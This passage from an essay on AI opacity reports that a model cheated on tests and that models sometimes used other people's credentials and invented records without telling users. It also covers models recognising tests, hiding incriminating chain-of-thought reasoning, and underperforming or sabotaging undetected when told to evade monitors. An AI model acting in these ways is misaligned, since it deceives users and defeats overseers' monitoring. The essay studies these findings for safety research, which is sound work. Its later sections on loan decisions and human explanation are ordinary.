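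METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported other misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A good record could then mean that the model was either safer or more evasive, and METR thinks that telling which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

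### What other evidence can add

One reply is to monitor models in real use, which avoids having to assume that a test is realistic. By the rule of three, misbehaviour at a rate of 5% should show up within about 60 conversations. A rate of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 conversations, or 60,000 if the monitoring program catches only half the cases. This approach assumes that monitors can recognise misbehaviour and that people can tolerate the harm done before it is detected. OpenAI adds that its researchers' work may not resemble what other customers do, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Models may also notice the monitoring. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may understand its oversight of them better than its researchers believe.

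Developers can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates the responses of any software it tries to use. If the simulated responses are inconsistent, the new model may detect the test. Later models may also recognise tests that earlier ones did not, so developers have to keep checking. OpenAI also uses AI auditors that search for misbehaviour by changing a task and trying again. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These findings are useful, but an auditor's success rate does not show how often users encounter such behaviour.

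Anthropic also tries to train its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. If the training worked, a model's ability to recognize a test would be harmless, but researchers would still need evidence from real use to confirm that it had worked.

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to accept a flattering result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design all tested the model before release. But if their tests are similar to the developer's, the model can recognise those too. Outsiders add most when they can see training records, incidents and monitoring data inside the company, which depends on the company giving them access and letting them publish. For example, OpenAI had the right to review METR's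 post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators also need to test the version of a model that gets released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR had an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Results for one version may not hold for another, as with the retrained networks that D'Amour and colleagues compared.

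The remaining option is to look inside the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The best support for this comes from an experiment where researchers already knew how the model behaved outside tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Researchers don't know in advance how an ordinary model behaves when it takes a case to be real, so they have to assume that they have found the signals that matter and haven't disturbed anything else. The two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result show how hard the second assumption is to check.

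Reading a model's chain of thought is easier. METR thinks OpenAI was right not to train its model against what its chain of thought revealed, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that this method misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It also works only to the extent that the written reasoning matches what produced the model's answer.

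## How well do people and language models explain their own decisions?

Nearly everyone can recognise a handwritten 2, but whatever rule they give for recognising one, Hinton can find a 2 that breaks it. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he said the same is true when a radiologist reads a scan.

People recognize a 2 without being aware of any steps. A radiologist may likewise see at once that a patch on the film looks wrong, then compare it with last year's film, consider the patient's age, and recommend a biopsy. That recommendation is a different kind of decision, and Hinton's example doesn't show that people are unable to explain it. Psychologists have been testing how well people explain their choices since the 1970s.

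### When people give the wrong reason

The best-known evidence on Hinton's side is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 shoppers picked the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

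In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions they thought were unrelated. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across several such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from about 10% to about 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

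Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their behaviour mostly by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would. They supported this with a study in which students read a job applicant's file and rated her. The researchers varied facts about her at random, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview, and asked the students how each fact had affected their ratings. The students' answers were mostly inaccurate, and closely resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file. Both groups were accurate about how the facts affected the students' ratings of her intelligence.

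Confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that gets the real cause wrong. The clearest cases come from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had treated it by cutting the nerves between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives what the eyes see on the right. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. From a set of pictures, he then picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The right half of his brain had presumably picked the shovel to go with the snow, but the left half, which controlled his speech, had not received the image of the snow.

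That case shows that a person can give a fluent but wrong explanation without noticing that anything is missing. It doesn't show how often other people do this, because in most people the half of the brain that speaks gets information from the other half.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in people with ordinary brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice choice blindness. One participant explained a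 swapped choice by saying "I like earrings", although the woman he had really chosen wore none. Participants explained swapped choices in about as much detail, and with about as much confidence, as real ones.

### What people can explain

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978 that the useful question was when people can report the causes of their behaviour, not whether they can. They objected that the experimenters had deliberately hidden the influences they then asked about. They also thought Nisbett and Wilson's view was hard to refute, because its defenders could attribute any accurate report to a lucky guess.

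They also pointed out that participants couldn't see an effect that appears only when researchers compare groups. In the detergent study, about 20 of every 100 students who learned the word pairs gave the expected answer, and about 10 of those 20 would have given it anyway. A student who explained her answer by saying that her mother used Tide may well have been right. The experiment shows that the word pairs affected some students, but not which ones.

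The shoppers' explanations may also have been more accurate than they seem. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that position may have influenced the shoppers only indirectly, through the order in which they examined the stockings. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, comparing each new pair with her favourite so far. Because the pairs are identical, she is equally likely to prefer either one in each comparison. The last pair therefore wins half the time, while the first has to win three comparisons in a row and is chosen only an eighth of the time. This makes the rightmost pair four times as popular as the leftmost, close to what Nisbett and Wilson found. A shopper who says "this pair felt softer than the last one" could then be accurately reporting what decided each comparison, even though the difference in softness was imaginary.

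Newell and Shanks proposed stricter conditions for testing what people know about their own decisions. For example, researchers should ask about the information that actually drives the choice, and ask soon afterward, before people forget. Many famous demonstrations of unconscious influence are weak by these standards.

Choice blindness is harder to dismiss, but the evidence also has limits. The choices didn't matter much to the participants, and those who missed a swap were explaining a choice they never made. Their explanations had to be wrong, so they don't show whether these people would have explained their real choices correctly. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, they first interviewed people to help them recall how they had chosen, then showed them the swapped photograph. Detection rose from about a third of cases to 80%.

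Studies of choices between options with several clear attributes give a more favourable picture of how well people explain their decisions. Suppose someone makes a hundred choices between flats that differ in rent, size and journey to work. A researcher can estimate how much weight she gives each attribute from patterns in her choices, such as repeatedly accepting £100 more in rent to save ten minutes of travel but not to save five. The researcher can then ask her how much each attribute mattered and compare her answers with the estimates. In experiments of this kind published in 2025, Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson and colleagues found that people reported their weights, and how they had combined the attributes, fairly accurately.

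In these experiments, the researchers tell participants which attributes are relevant, so the results can't show whether people would notice a hidden influence such as the order of the flats. But they count against Hinton's suggestion that people just make up a story when pressed. People seem able to explain a decision reasonably well if they made it by comparing a few things they could name and someone asks them soon afterwards. They are much worse at explaining how they recognised something, and they tend to leave out influences they didn't notice or would have thought irrelevant.

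A radiologist who recommends a biopsy because a patch has grown since last year can probably report that reason correctly, and a colleague can check it by measuring the patch. But the radiologist may have no idea what first made the patch look suspicious.

### A model that adds one way and describes another

Language models explain their answers at least as fluently as people do, and researchers can sometimes compare the explanation with what happened inside the model. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin also traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the total by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60, which gave a number near 92. The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a number ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95.

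When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, in which people described how people add. Nisbett and Wilson's account of the students who rated the job applicant is much the same. In both cases, the explanation comes from general knowledge of what usually happens, so it will be right only when that matches what happened this time.

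Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that three mid-sized language models use a version of the circle method. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that solves several smaller sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately computes the remainders when the total is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. A textbook account of addition would probably be wrong for these models too, but of these examples, only Anthropic's includes a comparison between the method and the model's own description.

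In that example, Claude had answered in one word and had no written steps to look back at. When a model writes out a chain of thought, the steps become part of the input for what follows, so they can help to produce the answer. Anthropic's researchers found one case where they did. The problem required the square root of 0.64, and the model did compute the square root of 64, as its written steps said.

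But when the same model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. Its internal features suggested that it was guessing. In another case, the user suggested an answer to a similar problem, and the model adjusted its steps to reach it. A reader who saw only the text would have had trouble telling the real calculation from the guess or the adjusted steps.

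### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

If a model's reasoning produced its answer, changing the reasoning should often change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a language model with 175 billion weights. In one multiple-choice problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% in its working to 20%. The model continued from the altered step, got 6%, and chose a wrong answer.

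In one experiment, researchers cut a language model's written reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time and raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. On school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easier science questions right with or without reasoning, so its answer to these was usually determined before it wrote anything.

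Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning helped only by giving it more time to calculate. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no improvement over answering immediately. They also tested whether the particular wording carried hidden information. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same. These results suggest that the model used the ordinary meaning of its written steps, at least on problems where it used them at all. The tests were run on a 2023 model whose reasoning was about four sentences long, so the results may not apply to today's models, which can write thousands of words before answering.

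Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by measuring how often written reasoning changed each model's answer. On seven of eight tasks, it changed the answers of a model with 175 billion weights less often than those of a model with 13 billion. In a separate test with addition problems, larger models relied less on written reasoning than smaller ones, and every model relied on it less when the problems were easier. The researchers concluded that more capable models often give less faithful reasoning.

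*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found the same trend in another family of models, Llama 2, but questioned what it meant, because the measure closely followed accuracy. For example, a model that gets 96% of questions right both with and without reasoning can give different answers to at most 8% of them, even if every word of its reasoning is true. Similarly, a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may help a child by writing out "7 × 7 is 49, plus 7 is 56", which is correct but isn't how the person got the answer.

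So the trend shows that bigger models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise them by reading it. It doesn't show that bigger models are more likely to misreport their reasons.

### How often do models mention a hint?

A more direct test is to give a model a reason for its answer and see whether it mentions that reason. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The stockings experiment was similar, but with shoppers or students, researchers could only compare groups. The same model can answer the question both ways, so researchers can usually tell which individual answers the hint changed.

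Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also found that when training rewarded models for answers that relied on hints, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

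Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Excluding one hint that only changed the order of the options, the models switched to the suggested answer in about a third of runs (10,276). How often they mentioned the hint varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | How often its reasoning mentioned the hint |
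|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models also differed widely in how often they mentioned the hints, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all 12 models, the number of weights a model used at each step accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, mentioned the hints 56.3% and 81.0% of the time. The 12-model comparison is better evidence about scale and honesty than Lanham and colleagues' comparison, because it counts only cases where something is known to have changed the answer.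 But with so few models, trained in many different ways, it could easily miss a real effect of size.

The percentages also depend heavily on how researchers run the test, so none of them is a fixed measure of a model's honesty. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, nearly twice as often as in Chen and colleagues'. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his criteria for a mention were broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Even on the same answers, two ways of judging mentions gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

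A planted hint also looks out of place in an exam question, which may be why a model mentions it. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints that were either harmful or helpful. The model mentioned the harmful hints 94.6% of the time and the helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If models mostly mention influences that seem out of place, tests with strange hints will overstate how openly they report ordinary influences.

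Some failures to mention a hint may be less serious than they seem. A hint about a professor's opinion could lead the model to search more for arguments supporting the professor's answer. If one of those arguments then influenced the model's choice, the written argument would be part of the real cause, as a shopper's impression of softness might have been. But the explanation would still omit the hint's influence, which the user would want to know about.

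Unlike the researchers, users who see only a model's final answer may also not find out about a hint mentioned in its private reasoning. Young counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the information. But the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

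Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and the model may have been inclined to say yes before it wrote either. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

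### Can models observe their own internal states?

A language model may describe itself accurately without examining its internal state. For example, it can correctly write that it is a transformer because its training text included that fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets a stricter standard. The description must be accurate and must change when the internal state changes. The model also can't have inferred it by reading its own earlier output, and must have registered something about the state before describing it. If researchers activate the model's internal representation of love and it writes "I am thinking about love", it may not meet this last condition, because the activation could have directly caused it to write the word.

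Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts into Anthropic's models. To get a pattern for capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's neuron values while it processed text in capitals and subtracted the values for a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's internal values during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

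Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but succeeded only about 20% of the time, even at the most suitable layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models often add details nobody can verify. Opus 4.1's description of the thought about shouting as overly intense may be such an embellishment.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally described the word as an accident. But if they also planted the concept of bread in its internal values from before that point, it described the word as intentional. This suggests that the model was checking the word against a record of what it had been about to write. People in the 2005 experiment mostly failed to notice that someone had swapped their photographs, but two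 faces are easier to confuse than an out-of-place word and a sensible one. Lindsey's experiment also shows how a model's explanation can be wrong even when it consults its own states, since the researchers had falsified the record.

Models may detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers contained clear signs that it had detected the change. These signs faded in the last few layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported the planted concepts 39.9% of the time, up from 0.3%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the model was not simply saying yes more often.

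The model was less good at naming the concept. If the nine possible concepts were equally common, always naming the right one would provide about 3.17 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of nine). The model provided 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 with the document. The result is a reason not to take a model's denials at face value, and to be careful with its positive reports, since their frequency depends so much on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test and tells the model in advance that half the trials will contain no planted concept.

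None of this comes close to showing that a model can explain its decisions. Noticing that the concept of bread is unusually strong is much simpler than working out why one loan application seemed riskier than another. The adding example also shows that a model can confidently describe its method without any apparent access to that method.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

A chain of thought can be useful to a supervisor without being a complete explanation. Someone checking whether a model is cheating only needs the text to reveal the cheating, not everything else that affected the answer. Researchers call this kind of usefulness monitorability. Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that chains of thought can remain very informative for this purpose even when they are not strictly faithful.

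Monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely released model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's more detailed report on the model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

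Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade its monitors. It deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being caught, and sometimes completed sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. These tests show that Astra can evade monitors when instructed, but they don't show that it does so on its own. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be because Astra wrote down less evidence of its misbehaviour.

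OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write down its steps to solve a harder one. That is reassuring for now, but the larger models that Lanham and colleagues tested could do more sums without relying on written working. If the same holds for planning and programming, a stronger model will be able to do more of its work without writing it down.

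A model's design could also reduce how much of its reasoning it needs to write out. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more calculation between written words, where a monitor that reads only text can't follow it. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

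## Does human opacity excuse machine opacity?

People sometimes give false reasons for their decisions without knowing it, but banks, courts and hospitals still let them decide. Hinton thinks we should treat machines the same way. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this argument in more detail in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They object to the double standard of asking for more transparency from machines than from people who make the same decisions.

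Suppose Ana, a freelance translator, applies to two banks for the same loan. At the first, a loan officer reads her file, talks to her and turns her down, saying her income is too irregular. The second bank uses a neural network, which puts her chance of repaying at 0.73. The bank requires 0.80, so it also turns her down, and an explanation tool lists irregular income as the main factor. Both explanations could be wrong, since the officer may have disliked her clothes and the network may have relied on her postcode.

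### The double-standard argument

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as the people who make such decisions.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. One researcher they quote thinks lenders decide largely on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds, so a well-dressed applicant does better than an unshaven one. According to a review of the research, publicity about a case affects judges much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, so how the judge reached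 that view may stay hidden.

The second premise depends on what an explanation is for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. When Ana asks the officer why he refused her, she wants the last kind of explanation, and an account of his neurons would not help her. Zerilli and colleagues think software can already offer something comparable. For example, a car insurer's program can show a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

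They therefore criticise a British House of Lords committee. In 2018 it opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions, a standard few loan officers could meet. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks.

Hill's version is somewhat stronger than what Zerilli and colleagues say. They support a right to explanation and say they want more transparency in general. They object to rules that require an account of a machine's inner workings when nobody requires one of a person's.

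Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also think people are asking for the wrong thing when they demand transparency. They argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions depend more on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. By that standard, the officer's explanation might be good enough even if he really refused Ana because of her clothes, since irregular income can be a sound reason to refuse a loan. But he might approve a better-dressed translator whose income is just as irregular, so a good justification for one decision doesn't show that the bank treats similar people alike.

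### Why people think they understand a judge

The double standard could arise because people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this idea in *The Human Black-Box* (2022). In each of the first three experiments, about 400 online participants read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm. Some immediately rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

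| Decision | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this prisoner to reoffend? | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| How good is this job applicant's video interview? | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Does this MRI scan show disease? | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings by about 2.1 points for judges but only 0.9 for the algorithm that replaced them. The other two experiments showed the same pattern, although people still felt they understood recruiters somewhat better than algorithms.

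Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does it the same way, but are less likely to assume this about an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict who will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. In the first group, participants' ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain the judge's method, compared with 0.48 in the second. What participants were told made no clear difference to the fall for the algorithm. In another experiment, the illusion of understanding radiologists shrank when participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist.

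This is good evidence that people are overconfident about human decisions. But the researchers relied on people's own ratings, so they didn't measure how much people actually know about judges. Participants also had no information about how the judge or the algorithm worked, whereas Ana could talk to her loan officer. Even if an illusion leads people to ask more of algorithms, there may also be good reasons to ask more of them.

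Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it holds opaque but more accurate algorithms to a stricter standard than less accurate people. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*, the science writer Emma Young (2022) replies that "more accurate" is an important condition, and that clear evidence of greater accuracy in hiring, health care and criminal punishment would do more to persuade sceptics.

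### Reasons that affect the next decision

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, challenges the first premise. He accepts that people sometimes get the causes of their decisions wrong, but thinks the reasons they give are reliable overall, partly because giving a reason also commits them to acting on it later. Once the officer has told Ana that her income is too irregular, his colleagues will expect him to apply the same test to everyone. If he then approves a builder with an equally irregular income, they may accuse him of inconsistency. To avoid this, he may start considering irregular income, even if it played no part in Ana's case. His explanation would then help people predict his later decisions.

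The second bank's explanation tool has no such effect on the network. It can keep reporting "irregular income" while the network continues to rely on postcodes. Peters gives the example of a tool that attributes a system's predictions of reoffending to people's age when the system actually uses their ethnicity. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will often predict the system's output correctly. But it will fail for people who don't fit the correlation, and will keep failing until a programmer notices.

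Peters draws part of his evidence from later research on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had first rejected and then defended. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy. Many accepted the false rating and explained it, and their opinions could stay changed for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons.

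These studies show that people stick to a position they have defended, but not that they apply a stated reason consistently to new cases, as Ana's officer would have to. Peters also notes that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, and infers that they mostly act consistently with the reasons they give. But an accuser has to know about both decisions, and Ana will never see the builder's file. The effect is therefore likely to be strongest where colleagues review each other's work, as in medicine and the courts, both of which Peters mentions.

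Peters's second argument is about where people's hunches come from. An officer whose training taught him to look for unpaid bills may, after ten years, do it without noticing. His judgement is then opaque even to him, but it began as a rule with a reason behind it. A network's habits come from correlations in its training data, and it can acquire them without anyone's approval. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices the same way they absorb good rules.

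He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and his argument supports that, but it leaves open whether people or networks are more transparent on average. Networks do have the advantage of consistency. An unchanged network will normally give the same file the same score every time, while an officer may judge it more strictly before lunch.

Peters was writing about separate programs that explain a network's output afterwards. A language model's written reasoning can influence the rest of a conversation, but it wouldn't commit the model to treating the next applicant the same way unless the bank saved the reasoning and supplied it again.

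### Equally opaque but less predictable

Hill is willing to grant the first premise but rejects the second. He argues that two decision-makers can be equally opaque while one is much more dangerous. His most extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that an AI system might follow its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. A human official won't make that decision, however opaque their reasoning.

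The same point applies to ordinary lending. If the officer has hidden reasons for refusing Ana, they are probably familiar ones, such as her accent, her clothes or a bad loan he made last month. His manager can guard against these without knowing his reasons, for instance by having a colleague decide from the file alone. But the network might have learned that people who fill in the form after midnight are less likely to repay, and nobody at the bank would think to check for that. Hill worries that AI systems will create new forms of discrimination as well as copy old ones.

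He says people's hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, while AI systems change quickly and differ widely in their designs, goals and training data. The experiments described earlier give this some support. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with almost identical test scores could behave differently on unfamiliar images, and the COVID-19 networks relied on letters at the edge of an X-ray, which no doctor would use as a sign of disease.

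But Hill's argument shows only that the bank needs more assurance about the network than about the officer. To conclude that it needs more transparency, he also has to show that testing can't provide that assurance. He accepts that the difference might disappear if people had long observed one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly. So a bank might have a good reply to him if it had used the same network for twenty years, but not if it retrained the network every month.

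### Two cases for a higher standard

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that people should ask more of machines than of humans in two kinds of situation.

In the first, the fault lies in the system's design. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, software had pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. We could explain this in terms of beliefs by saying that the software "thought" the nose was too high. That would be true in a sense, but it would leave out the fact engineers needed to know, that the software relied on a single sensor. Similarly, the network might treat Ana's income as irregular because a database had lost half her invoices. Citing her irregular income would correctly describe what the network relied on, but it would hide the fault.

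People can have faults of this kind too. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention patients whose involuntary swearing is better explained by a neurological disorder than by any intention. But they argue that a program is usually easier to inspect and change than a brain, and that its designers are responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for the design of a loan officer. They conclude that a higher standard for programs should be the default, though a large enough benefit from an opaque system could override it.

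The aircraft example shows that investigators need access to a system's design, but it is imperfect because engineers wrote the aircraft's software and could read it. Knowing a neural network's design doesn't tell investigators what it has learned. Even so, researchers can do things to a network that they can't do to a loan officer, such as switching off one part and running it again. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had claimed that machines could become more transparent than people. Nanda and colleagues have since explained most of what one small network does, and nobody has a comparable account of how a person decides on a loan.

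The second situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, which are systems whose reasons people have no way to express. They imagine a network that recognises dogs and relies heavily on the quantity

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. An explanation tool might translate it as "pointed ears", but nobody could check whether the translation was faithful. The network therefore can't give the kind of reason that Zerilli and colleagues consider sufficient.

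This is a problem for the first premise when the inputs are pixels. It matters less for loans, because income and debt already mean something to Ana. Even if she can't understand how the network combines them, the bank can tell her that an extra £200 a month would have changed the result. Günther and Kasirzadeh say people should fall back on explanations of the design when no ordinary reason is available, but a list of a dog-recogniser's layers and weights wouldn't explain its answer either. With such a network, we can currently either rely on tests or not use it.

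### Questioning and punishing

Ana can ask the officer whether her income or her debts mattered more, and what would have changed his mind. She can also tell him that the gap in her earnings was maternity leave, and he may reconsider. The network takes only the information on the form, which may have no box for maternity leave. Stewart (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Explanation* that lawyers in court can cross-examine a person but not an algorithm. A chatbot could answer Ana's questions, but models often describe their own methods inaccurately.

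The officer may do so too, and asking more people doesn't always help. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others, in which people were more willing to let someone jump a queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even the empty one "because I have to make copies". They take this to suggest that groups may accept poor justifications. The experiment is weak evidence about a bank's credit committee, since the empty reason made no difference when the person had many pages to copy.

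The bank can also discipline the officer for favouring his friends, but it can't punish the network. Zerilli and colleagues reply that punishment exists because people have motives to misbehave, and machines have no such motives. That seems right for a network that only scores loans, since it can't take a bribe. It is less clear for language models, because METR found GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in tests instead of solving the problems. If nobody can punish a network, people will want to hold its owners responsible, which is difficult unless somebody can find out what went wrong.

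The officer also has a right to privacy, which the network lacks. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote that privacy protects people from intrusive kinds of transparency. The bank can't demand to read the officer's diary for signs of prejudice, but it can record everything its network does.

### One mistake, many times

Stewart also points out that an algorithm decides thousands of cases the same way. If Ana's officer misjudges her, an officer at another bank may not, but if every bank uses the same network, she will get the same answer everywhere.

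Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10% of them. If loan officers make the decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three banks will refuse about 10,000 × 0.1³ = 10 people. If the banks use the same neural network instead, all three will refuse the same 1,000 people.

Officers' mistakes aren't really unrelated, though, because people share prejudices. Suppose one applicant in ten dresses badly, and officers wrongly refuse 55% of those applicants but only 5% of the others. The average is still 10%, but the number refused everywhere rises to

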